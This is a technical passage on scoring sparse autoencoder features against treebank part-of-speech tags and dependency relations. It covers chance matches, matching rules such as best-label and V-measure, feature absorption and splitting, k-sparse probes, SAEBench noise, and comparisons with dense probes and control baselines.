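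The best-label rule is the most prone to chance matches because it searches over labels as well. A feature that fires on only one token, for example, has perfect precision for that token's tag.

Requiring a minimum number of firings removes the most extreme flukes. With ten random firings per feature instead of five, the expected number of features that fire only on nouns falls from 14 to 0.001. Less extreme ones remain even with a stricter minimum. If every feature fired on 20 random tokens, more than 50 features would still have a precision of at least 50%, three times the base rate. A high minimum also excludes features that fire rarely because what they detect is rare, such as an uncommon conjunction.

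Choosing features on one part of the text and scoring them on another is more reliable. On new text, only about 16% of the 14 lucky features' firings would be on nouns. Bondielli and colleagues choose features on GUM's training split and check them on its test split. It's best to divide the text by document, because two halves of one document share names and a topic. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* selects features on half the documents for each topic and estimates their scores on the other half.

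The shuffled-label test described for mutual information also works here if the researcher repeats the entire search for the best match on every shuffle. Klotz and colleagues use a different baseline. They match SAE features from image models to human-annotated attributes in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Untrained SAEs with random weights also got higher matching scores as the number of features grew, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE matched by the same rule.

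For treebank tags, an untrained SAE is probably a stricter baseline than shuffling. It still receives the model's real activation vectors, and words with similar vectors often share a tag, so even a random direction can agree with a tag better than chance.

After the correction, a larger dictionary was not always better. The dictionaries tested on the bird photographs had up to 4,096 features, but one type of SAE scored highest with 256 and another with 512.

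### Lessons from part-of-speech induction

Computational linguists had already met this problem in part-of-speech induction, where a program sorts the words of an unlabelled text into clusters and researchers compare the clusters with a treebank's tags. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) tested seven such programs on Wall Street Journal text with 45 tags. The most common score was many-to-one accuracy, which assigns each cluster its most frequent tag and then measures the share of tokens tagged correctly. Several clusters may get the same tag, so this is the best-label rule with clusters in place of features.

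To see how the scores behave in extreme cases, they applied them to a supervised tagger and to three useless clusterings:

| Score | Supervised tagger | 45 random clusters | One cluster for all tokens | One cluster per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one accuracy | 97.9% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Many-to-one, cross-validated | 97.6% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| One-to-one accuracy | 97.9% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 0.01% |
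| V-measure | 96.0% | 0.02% | 0% | 35.4% |
| Variation of information (lower is better) | 0.35 bits | 9.81 bits | 4.33 bits | 15.82 bits |

Many-to-one accuracy gives a perfect score to a clustering that puts every token in its own cluster. The cross-validated version fixes this by choosing each cluster's tag on the first half of the text and counting correct tags on the second. A clustering with one token per cluster then scores zero, because none of its clusters from the first half appear in the second.

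For realistic numbers of clusters, however, cross-validation made almost no difference. As the number of clusters grew to 200, both versions rose to almost 85%. This increase can't be due to chance, since it also appeared on the second half of the text. Smaller clusters contain fewer different tags. An SAE with more features has the same advantage under the best-label rule, and scoring on held-out text will not remove it.

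One-to-one accuracy has the opposite bias. It peaked at around 25 to 30 clusters, well short of the 45 tags, and then fell, partly because clusters without a tag of their own get no credit.

V-measure, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, introduced to avoid such biases, combines two quantities:

homogeneity = 1 − H(tag | cluster) / H(tag)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | tag) / H(cluster)

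Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one tag, and completeness is 1 if every tag falls in only one cluster. V-measure is their harmonic mean, which equals mutual information divided by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. Variation of information is the sum of the two conditional entropies, H(tag | cluster) + H(cluster | tag), so identical groupings score 0 bits. Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out that its possible range grows with dataset size, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

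They also describe a "problem of matching", which affects every score that first pairs clusters with labels. Suppose 15 words, five each of nouns, verbs and adjectives, are grouped into three clusters of five. Three words in each cluster share a main tag, which is different for each cluster. The other two words have different tags in one clustering and the same tag in another. Every matched pair has an F1 of 0.6 in both clusterings, but the V-measure is 0.14 for the first and 0.39 for the second, because each cluster in the second contains only two tags instead of three.

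The same problem is much larger for an SAE. With 17 tags, the best-feature rule scores at most 17 of the 131,072 features. The others could change completely without affecting the score, as long as none became a better match for a tag.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues recommend V-measure for comparing clusterings of different sizes, but it does not transfer easily to SAEs. It requires each token to belong to exactly one cluster, and dozens of SAE features fire on each token. Treating every distinct combination of active features as a cluster would put nearly every token in a cluster by itself. V-measure is still 35.4% in that case, because homogeneity is perfect. Assigning each token to its strongest feature gives usable clusters, but a noun feature that was always second strongest would never count.

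### A dictionary of word forms

The earlier imaginary dictionary with one feature per word form is a good test of how far small clusters can raise a score. Here are five of its features, with invented counts:

| Word form | Tokens | Tags | Precision for its best tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 600 DET | 1.00 |
| of | 300 | 300 ADP | 1.00 |
| that | 100 | 45 SCONJ, 40 PRON, 15 DET | 0.45 |
| have | 80 | 50 AUX, 30 VERB | 0.63 |
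| book | 20 | 18 NOUN, 2 VERB | 0.90 |

Giving each feature its best tag gets 1,013 of the 1,100 tokens right, or 92%. This equals the lexical baseline, the score of a tagger that gives each word its most common tag regardless of context. On new text the score would be slightly lower, since some words would have no feature.

The baseline is high in real text too. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, knowing the word removed about 82% of the uncertainty about its tag, so a dictionary of word forms would have a homogeneity of about 0.82. Features can therefore score high under the best-label rule even if they contain no grammar beyond word identity.

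Under the best-feature rule, such a dictionary scores poorly on open classes, where no single word has much recall, but not on closed ones. In the table, the feature for "the" has an F1 of 0.99 for DET. An SAE may therefore score better on determiners than on nouns simply because determiners have fewer word forms.

A researcher can check whether a feature tracks a grammatical category or only single words by splitting the text by word form instead of by sentence, so that the forms used to choose features do not appear in the scoring. Features for single words then won't fire on the held-out forms, while a feature for determiners in general still would. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend that a grammatical feature should follow the grammatical contrast when the words change.

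### Categories split over several features

Matching rules can also understate agreement. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a token's first letter in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". Both are easy to interpret, but neither detects both forms of the letter.

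If a category is split evenly over n features that fire only on that category, each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). That is 0.67 for two features, 0.40 for four and 0.18 for ten. The best-feature rule and one-to-one assignment both give the category this score, even though the features together match it perfectly.

Klotz and colleagues address this by matching each label to a group of features that counts as firing when any member fires. Suppose 1,150 of 1,600 nouns are singular and 450 are plural, and each kind has a perfect feature. The procedure first picks the feature that agrees best with NOUN, using a variant of F1 that favours precision. This is the singular feature, which has an ordinary F1 of 0.84. The procedure then removes the tokens that this feature covers and picks the best match for the remaining 450 nouns, which is the plural feature.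 It stops when adding another feature would not raise the group's F1, which in this example is 1 after the second feature.

Groups of up to three features matched the annotations better than the best single feature for every type of SAE tested. When groups could have up to 20 features, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five.

The procedure treats a group of features as firing when any one of them fires, so it works only if each feature covers part of the category and together they cover all of it. One of the researchers' examples doesn't meet this condition. They suggest that "striped belly" might be split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly region, but that group would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. The same problem would arise in grammar if plural nouns were split into a feature for nouns and a feature for plural words of any kind. Detecting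 plural nouns from those two features would take a rule that requires both to fire, or a classifier that can weigh them.

Scoring groups of features also makes chance matches more likely. If a label covers 20 of 10,000 tokens and 100,000 features each fire on one random token, about 200 features will fire on labelled tokens, roughly ten for each. A group of 20 could then match the label perfectly even though its features fire at random. Limiting groups to three features would cap the F1 in this example at 0.26.

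### Recall lost to more specific features

In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one. Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, that did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction aligned with "starts with S" about a fifth as well as the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, deleting the feature no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the word.

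A small experiment shows why SAEs learn to do this. The researchers trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data with four underlying properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When property 1 could occur only with property 0, the feature for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 represented both. The SAE then used one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction.

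Grammar has many such hierarchies, since every plural noun is a noun and every passive auxiliary is an auxiliary. Suppose a noun feature has perfect precision but fails to fire on 20 frequent nouns that have their own features and make up 30% of all noun tokens. Its recall is 70% and its F1 is 0.82. If the text contains 2,000 noun forms, the feature still fires on 99% of them. Comparing the share of word forms a feature fires on with the share of tokens can therefore help distinguish absorption from a feature that was always narrow.

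The SAE's settings also affect these scores. In the first-letter experiments, features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The researchers regard their measured absorption rates as underestimates, because they counted only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and one specific feature clearly replaced it.

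Making the dictionary smaller doesn't solve the problem, because an SAE with too few features mixes correlated properties into the same feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, measured this in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features and found much more mixing at 4,096 and below, but some at every size. In a treebank comparison, a small dictionary may therefore blur categories that tend to occur together, while a large one leaves gaps in the general features. Differences in score between two SAEs may reflect their sizes more than what the model represents.

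### Averages over labels and features

A macro average weights every label equally, while a token-weighted average weights each label by its frequency. Suppose the best features have an F1 of 0.95 for PUNCT (1,300 tokens), 0.30 for NOUN (1,600 tokens) and 0.05 for SYM (10 tokens). The macro average is 0.43 and the token-weighted average is 0.59. If all ten symbols were percent signs, and the dictionary had a feature for that sign, the F1 for SYM would be 1. The macro average would rise to 0.75, while the token-weighted average would stay at 0.59.

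Klotz and colleagues report macro averages, which weight every label equally, while the clustering version of F1 that Rosenberg and Hirschberg discuss weights each class by its size. A macro average suits a claim about the whole set of categories, but the scores for the rarest labels are the noisiest and rise most when a large dictionary is searched for matches. A token-weighted average mostly reflects a few common tags, so a dictionary could miss half of the tagset and still score well.

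Averages over features have the same ambiguity. In the dictionary of word forms, the average precision of the five features is 0.80 if they are weighted equally and 0.92 if they are weighted by how often they fire. In a real SAE, features that rarely fire make up most of an unweighted average, and they are also the most likely to match a label by chance.

### Merged labels

A feature can score poorly because the treebank's categories are narrower than what it responds to. If a feature fires on 40% of all tokens and a tag applies to 16% of all tokens, the feature's precision for that tag cannot exceed 40% (16/40), however regular its behaviour. Merging several tags into one class raises that limit.

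In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of this kind in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test for grammar, they used 10,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, an older collection of American English with its own detailed tagset, and reduced the tags to about 20 categories such as noun, verb and article. No single category predicted well when the dense features fired. They then merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", which predicted the firing of many dense features in the early layers with an AUC of about 0.8.

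This AUC measures how well the class predicts the firing, which is the reverse of the usual direction. Since class and firing are both yes-or-no values, it equals the average of the share of firings that are on content words and the share of silent tokens that are not content words. Quite different features can have the same AUC. If half of all tokens are content words, a feature that fires on 40% of tokens reaches 0.8 with a precision of 86% and a recall of 69%, while a feature that fires on 20% of tokens reaches 0.8 with a precision of 98% and a recall of 39%.

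The dense features also complicate matching because they tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one pair in layer 2, one feature fires on content words and the other on function words and proper nouns. One-to-one assignment could match the two features to different labels and count two successes, although together they describe a single axis in the model's activations.

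Merging labels adds another search, because there are 2¹⁷ (131,072) ways to choose which of the 17 UD tags go into a merged class. Trying them all would produce good matches for many features by chance. Sun and colleagues proposed their merged class after the narrower categories had done poorly, but it follows the familiar division between content words and function words, so it is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Scoring the same features on GUM would be a simple check, since UD's open class contains the same kinds of words plus interjections.

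## Probes restricted to k features

A k-sparse probe can match both a category that is split over several features and one that requires two features at once. It is a linear classifier that may use at most k features, each with its own weight:

score = b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

The probe predicts the label when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights and the offset b, usually by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. k has no fixed upper limit (the tag classifier of Bondielli and colleagues uses 498 features), but a claim about a small group of features needs a k small enough for a person to inspect them.

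With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one feature's activation. Training sets the threshold, so weak activations where the label is absent need not count as false positives, as they would with a threshold of zero. The weight can also be negative, in which case the probe predicts the label where the feature is inactive. A one-feature probe can therefore score well even if its feature has poor precision at a threshold of zero.

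### Choosing the features

An SAE with 131,072 features contains 8.6 billion pairs and about 3 × 10²³ groups of five, so nobody can try them all. The usual procedure, which SAE researchers took over from Gurnee and colleagues, ranks the features first:

1. Divide the annotated text by document into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, score each feature for its association with the label and rank the features.
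3. Keep the k highest-ranked features.
4. Train a new logistic classifier on those k features alone.
5. Measure its F1 or accuracy on the test part.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several values of k.

Step 4 is necessary because the weights in a large classifier depend on one another. For example, one feature may have a negative weight that cancels a second feature's false positives. If the ranking drops the first feature, the second feature's old weight is too high.

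Gurnee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the k inputs to a probe, using individual neurons instead of SAE features. The simplest is the mean difference, a neuron's average activation on tokens with the label minus its average on the rest. Mutual information also scores each neuron separately. The L1 method trains one classifier on many neurons, penalising the sum of the absolute weights to push most of them to zero, then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Exact search uses an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best group of k neurons. The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over all their models and tasks, with the best layer chosen for each.

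| Way of choosing neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

Mean difference takes less than a hundredth of the time of exact search and scores about 0.01 lower at k = 5 and k = 8. It falls behind as k grows because it rates each neuron separately and ignores overlap between neurons. The L1 method compares poorly at small k and better as k grows, because a neuron's weight in a large classifier is a poor guide to how well it does alone but a better guide to what it adds to others.

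L1 scores a higher F1 than exact search from k = 6. This is possible because exact search is proven optimal only for the classifier's loss on the training data, not for F1 on new data. The search also considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, and it often hit its one-minute time limit. The other methods started from the top 1,024 neurons in each layer by the same measure, so the table probably understates how much the methods differ.

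Mean difference has a further weakness for SAE features, which differ in the scale of their activations. Take the earlier noun candidates A (precision 0.95, recall 0.24) and B (precision 0.38, recall 0.95). If both have an activation of 1 whenever they fire, the mean difference is 0.24 for A and 0.65 for B. If A's activations are more than 2.8 times as strong as B's, A ranks first, even though each feature still fires on the same words as before. Dividing each feature's activations by their standard deviation or by their average when active removes this dependence on scale, but the two choices can produce different rankings.

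### When a poor ranking hides information

A low score at some k may mean that no group of k features matches the label, or that the ranking chose the wrong features. Suppose that 1,150 of 1,600 nouns are singular, that ten features each fire on exactly the singular nouns, and that one feature fires on exactly the plural ones. Ranking by mean difference puts the ten singular features first. The F1 for NOUN stays at 0.84 from k = 1 to k = 10, then rises to 1 at k = 11, when the plural feature enters. Exact search reaches 1 at k = 2. Anyone who ranked by mean difference and stopped at k = 10 would conclude that the features do not identify plural nouns.

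An SAE is unlikely to contain ten exact duplicates of a feature, because sparsity training discourages several features from firing for the same reason. Nothing comparable discourages duplicate neurons. SAE features that partly overlap would cause a smaller error of the same kind.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that such scores do not separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier. They used UD treebanks in nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, mainly with multilingual BERT, and tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

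Earlier studies ranked neurons with a classifier and then evaluated the ranking with the same classifier. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each of two classifiers, one linear and one based on Gaussian distributions, with each of seven rankings. Three of the rankings came from the linear classifier, the Gaussian method, and mean differences. Another three were the same rankings reversed, and the last was random.

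In almost half the cases, every normal ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In the rest, one classifier did better with neurons from a random or reversed ranking than the other did with the neurons it ranked highest. A comparison that changed both the ranking and the classifier could therefore have favoured the worse ranking.

With few neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate using the Gaussian method's choices than its own. Its lower score with its own choices was therefore due to which neurons it selected, not to information missing from the vector. For larger groups, the linear classifier's own ranking was better, so a ranking that works at k = 5 may be a poor choice at k = 100.

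In most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian classifier won even with bad neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the classifier memorising words, since determiners, pronouns and other function words come from short lists.

Mean difference usually predicted attributes less well than the other two rankings, but it was the best at finding neurons that changed the model's output when altered. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 neurons from the mean-difference ranking towards the other gender made the model output the same word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, compared with 29% for 50 neurons from the linear ranking and 25% for 80 from the Gaussian one. Features chosen for their probe score are therefore not necessarily the best ones to intervene on.

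### Treebank labels in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues ran their probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest 524,288. Of more than 100 yes-or-no tasks, 67 use treebank sentences: 16 part-of-speech tags (all the UD tags except PART), 29 dependency relations, and 22 other properties, mostly morphological ones such as past tense and plural number.

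Positive examples make up 20% of the treebank datasets, far above the base rate of most relations, and this raises the F1 scores. For example, a probe for passive subjects with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have an F1 of 0.88 with 20% positives. Passive subjects are about half a percent of the tokens in the English Web Treebank, and at that base rate the same probe would have an F1 of 0.16.

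The negative examples can be any other tokens for tags and relations, but for a property such as verb tense they are other verbs, so the probe cannot succeed merely by detecting verbs. Relation probes lack this safeguard. About half of the plain subjects in the same treebank are pronouns attached to a verb, so a neuron that detects pronouns would have about 50% recall for nsubj without representing anything about subjects.

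To see whether larger models represent properties more sparsely, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on 256 neurons and gradually reduced the number, k, to 1, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights and retraining after each cut. For programming languages and facts about people, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score. For parts of speech, F1 at a given k hardly changed with model size, which surprised them. The largest model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, so its probe had many more to choose from but scored little better.

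Their explanation is that models learn the most useful properties first, and that even the smallest Pythia model has already learned parts of speech. A second process can work against greater sparsity, because larger models may split one neuron's role among several. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. The larger model represents capitals in more detail but scores lower at k = 1.

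The published curve for parts of speech averages 16 tags, so gains on some tags could hide losses on others. Gurnee and colleagues chart the scores of individual tags and relations but discuss only a few in the text.

The two verb neurons described earlier show why a grammatical neuron may fit no treebank label. The passive-verb neuron, in layer 8 of the largest model, fires on passive verbs and neighbouring prepositions, but also on past participles that modify a noun, like "written" in "the report written in May". The general verb neuron, in layer 9, does not fire on passive verbs.

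The two neurons nearly complement each other, so together they might cover verbs much better than either does alone. But a k-sparse probe takes all its inputs from one layer, so it would not find this pair. It would also miss any category that a model builds up over several layers.

### How the score changes with k

Suppose that ten features each fire on a different tenth of the words with a label, and on nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. A probe that gives k of them the same positive weight gets these scores:

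| k | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All ten features contribute equally, but the first five raise F1 to 0.67 and the last five add only 0.33. A flattening F1 curve is therefore weak evidence that the later features matter less. Plotting precision and recall separately avoids this problem.

A high score at k = 1 that barely rises as k increases supports the one-feature claim. A score that starts low and keeps rising up to hundreds of features suggests that no small group of features matches the label. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024 and then reached 90%. Probes for prefixes and suffixes also did poorly with few neurons but fairly well with all of them.

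When the score is low at k = 1 and high at a slightly larger k, there are several possible reasons. The label may be a union of subtypes, as in the table, or an intersection of properties. It may also be in superposition, meaning that the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Here is how two features could produce the same curve in each case, for a label on 100 of 1,000 words:

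| Case | Each feature fires on | Precision and recall of each | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | a different 50 of the labelled words | 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Intersection | all 100 labelled words and 100 related others | 0.5 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Superposition | all 100 labelled words and 100 unrelated others | 0.5 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the features never share a false alarm, so the probe is perfect if it requires both to fire.

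Unions are the easiest to recognise, because each feature has high precision and the features fire on different labelled words. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, and only one was active for any given athlete.

Intersection and superposition produce identical counts, so the researcher has to look at the false alarms to distinguish them. If the label is "plural noun", an intersection might combine a feature that also fires on singular nouns with one that also fires on plural pronouns. Each set of false alarms has something in common, which the researcher can confirm in the treebank because UD annotates number as well as part of speech. The first feature should score well on NOUN and the second on plural number. In superposition, no such label would fit the false alarms.

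The best-documented case of superposition in these experiments involves the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B fire on it and also on many unrelated phrases. Because the unrelated phrases differ between neurons, adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

The unrelated firings showed up only in a much larger body of text. The probing data for each compound contained only the compound and phrases that shared one of its two words, and many neurons looked almost perfect on it. A group's false alarms on ordinary text are therefore worth checking even when its probe score is near 1.

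SAEs are meant to undo superposition, so when a probe's score rises with k, a union or an intersection is a more likely cause for SAE features than for neurons. But an SAE with too few features can still mix unrelated properties in one feature, and the same check of false alarms would reveal this.

Another test is to intervene by removing a feature. If a noun feature and a plural feature jointly identify plural nouns, removing the plural feature should change the predicted number of a verb that agrees with the noun and have little effect on other predictions. Removing a feature that mixes unrelated properties should also change unrelated predictions, at least on words where those properties matter.

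More than one small group of features may predict a label well. Adding a redundant feature doesn't improve a sparse probe, so the probe can leave out features that carry the same information as the ones it uses. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and running the search again. If a second group does as well as the first, we can't call either one the model's representation of the label.

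### Sparse probing as an SAE benchmark

Researchers who develop SAEs use small-k probes to compare designs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes these probes as one of eight tests in a standard suite, which it runs on more than 200 SAEs. For each task, it ranks the features by mean difference and trains logistic classifiers with k = 1, 2 and 5, mainly emphasizing k = 1. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

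The 35 tasks involve identifying a person's profession, a product category, the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news article, or the language of a text or program. None is about syntax. Each example is a text of up to 128 tokens, and the test averages each feature's activation over the whole text. Averaging suits a topic, which is the same throughout a text, but not a part of speech, which changes from word to word. An SAE's score on this test is therefore no evidence of how well its features match part-of-speech tags or syntactic relations. The method is easy to adapt to treebanks if each example is one annotated word.

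An earlier benchmark comes slightly closer to grammar. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fit a one-feature probe to every feature for each of 61 tasks and keep the best probe for each task, so a preliminary ranking can't exclude the best feature. Some of the tasks come from the neuron study, including those on compound words, but none of those on tags or relations are included. The only grammar task is CoLA, in which the probe predicts whether a sentence is acceptable English.

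These probes use each feature's value before the TopK rule sets most values to zero. A feature can therefore pass the test for a label even if it never fires on words with that label. A treebank comparison meant to support the claim that a feature fires on nouns should use the values after TopK.

Another SAEBench test uses sparse probes to detect split categories. The test identifies features that represent a token's first letter, adding a feature to the group if going from k to k + 1 features raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the example of ten equal parts, each added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, so the rule finds all ten. With 64 or more equal parts, even the second feature adds less than 0.03, so the rule stops at one. It would therefore miss the split in a noun category spread evenly over hundreds of word-form features.

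How much should anyone trust small differences between such scores? Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds. The smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise depends on k and on the number of datasets:

| Version of the test | k | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
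|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench, 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Newer version, 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Newer version, 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

The newer version follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which found that sparse probes on SAE features do worse than ordinary logistic regression. It also replaces the plain logistic probe with an L1-penalised one and tunes the penalty by cross-validation. This change may partly explain its lower noise. A comparison on 17 tags has far fewer tasks than 113, so it is worth repeating with several random seeds and data splits.

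Chanin also checked the probes on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and measured how closely their dictionary entries matched the true features. Some labels corresponded to one true feature and others to a combination of true features joined by "and" or "or". The table shows the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the quality of the match. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the SAEs in the same order.

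| Label | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of two or three true features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For single-feature labels, k = 16 is too generous. Almost every SAE exceeds 99% accuracy, so the score no longer separates good SAEs from mediocre ones. For combined labels, k = 1 is too strict, because even a perfect dictionary has no single feature for the label.

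Some treebank tags probably correspond to a single feature and others to a combination of features. DET might correspond to one feature, while AUX, which UD extended to copulas, might be a combination. A comparison at k = 1 alone would then partly reflect how the annotation guidelines define each tag. Reporting several values of k for each tag makes this effect visible.

### Dependency relations

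Little published work scores SAE features on dependency relations. The 29 relation tasks of Gurnee and colleagues are the closest in method, but they use neurons and label only the dependent, not its head.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scores SAE features on syntactic roles, but without a treebank. Its concepts pair a position with a word, such as "actor" as subject or "see" as verb. The SAEs take one vector per sentence. For left-to-right models, this is the vector at the final full stop, which avoids the problem of relations that depend on later words. The score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. As expected, an ordinary TopK SAE scores lower than one the researchers trained to align its features with the concepts.

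This score can be high for a feature that detects only the word. Suppose "actor" is the subject in 5% of sentences and the object in another 5%, and a feature fires equally strongly on both. Among the sentences without "actor" as subject, about one in 19 contains the word. The feature's score for "actor as subject" is therefore about 0.97 if ties count as half, even though the feature carries no information about the role. Comparing only sentences that contain "actor" would give a score of 0.5.

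In their work on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov distinguish features for plural nouns from features for plural subjects of the main clause. The second kind combines a grammatical relation with a morphological property. Their interventions gave similar results with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. These interventions are evidence that the features help the model choose the verb, but they do not measure the features' precision or recall for subjects in ordinary text.

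*Seeing Syntax* uses standard syntactic parsing scores, including how often the probe finds the root, to evaluate the trees that DepProbe recovers without an SAE. The same scores could be used to evaluate SAE features if the probe's two matrices were restricted to k features.

A simpler first test would use only the nouns in a treebank. A researcher could train probes with k = 1, 2, 5 and 10 to separate subjects from objects, and a feature for nouns or pronouns in general would not help. A feature that fires after any verb could still do well, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it. The researcher could expose this shortcut by including nouns that follow one verb but are the subject of another, such as "answer" in "She knew the answer was wrong", provided they are scored after "was".

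## Comparison with dense probes and control baselines

Suppose a probe on five SAE features predicts NOUN with an F1 of 0.90. The features may represent nouns, but they could also represent common words, or be five features from a large dictionary that match the label by chance. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher scores the same label again with one part of the setup changed.

| Comparison | What the researcher scores | What a score similar to the features' would mean |
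|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | A linear classifier on the full activation vector | The few features hold nearly everything a linear classifier can read about the label |
| Lexical baseline | A lookup table of each word's usual label | The features may reflect only which word it is |
| Control task | The same probe on labels drawn at random for each word form | The probe may have memorised words |
| Frozen SAE | The same number of features from an SAE with random parts that training cannot change | Training those parts added little |
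| Random transformer | The same number of features from an SAE trained on a model with random weights | The language model's own training added little |

The dense probe's score usually serves as the upper end of the scale. The other four comparisons show how high a score can get without the property the researcher is looking for.

### Dense probes

A dense probe is usually a logistic regression with one weight per entry of the activation vector, so it has 4,096 weights for Llama-3-8B. If the dense probe and the SAE features both fail to predict a label, the layer does not encode the label linearly, and the low feature score does not indicate a flaw in the SAE. If the dense probe scores 0.97 and the best five features score only 0.40, the layer contains the information, but it is not concentrated in a few SAE features.

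In principle, SAE features can outperform a linear dense probe. Suppose a label applies to words whose vectors lie near either end of some direction, but not in the middle. A linear probe cannot separate both ends from the middle, but an SAE could have one feature for each end, and the sum of their activations would identify the label.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on raw activations. They had reason to expect the autoencoder probes to do better, because a classifier that picks from a few meaningful features should need fewer examples than one that fits thousands of weights. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, on tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence entails another. They took activations at the last token of each prompt, ranked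 the features by the difference in mean activation between the two classes, and trained probes on the top 16 or 128. The baselines were five methods that used the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because validation scores are noisy, so an SAE probe sometimes scores highest on validation data but does worse on test data than the method it replaced.

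The SAE probes also did not improve results on average when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. They did no better than logistic regression with randomly flipped labels, and often did worse when the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where the feature did not fire on the phrase at all. UD makes this kind of cross-language check easy for grammar, because researchers can take a noun feature found in an English treebank and score it on a French one with the same tags.

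A dense probe will probably beat a small group of features on treebank tags and relations too, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much. Reading only the last token puts SAE probes at a disadvantage, because a feature that fires on a relevant word may be silent by the end of the prompt. They don't have this disadvantage in a treebank, where each word has its own label. On the other hand, a treebank offers many more training examples, which should help the dense probe more because it has more weights to fit. AUC is also a poor guide to precision when a label is rare.

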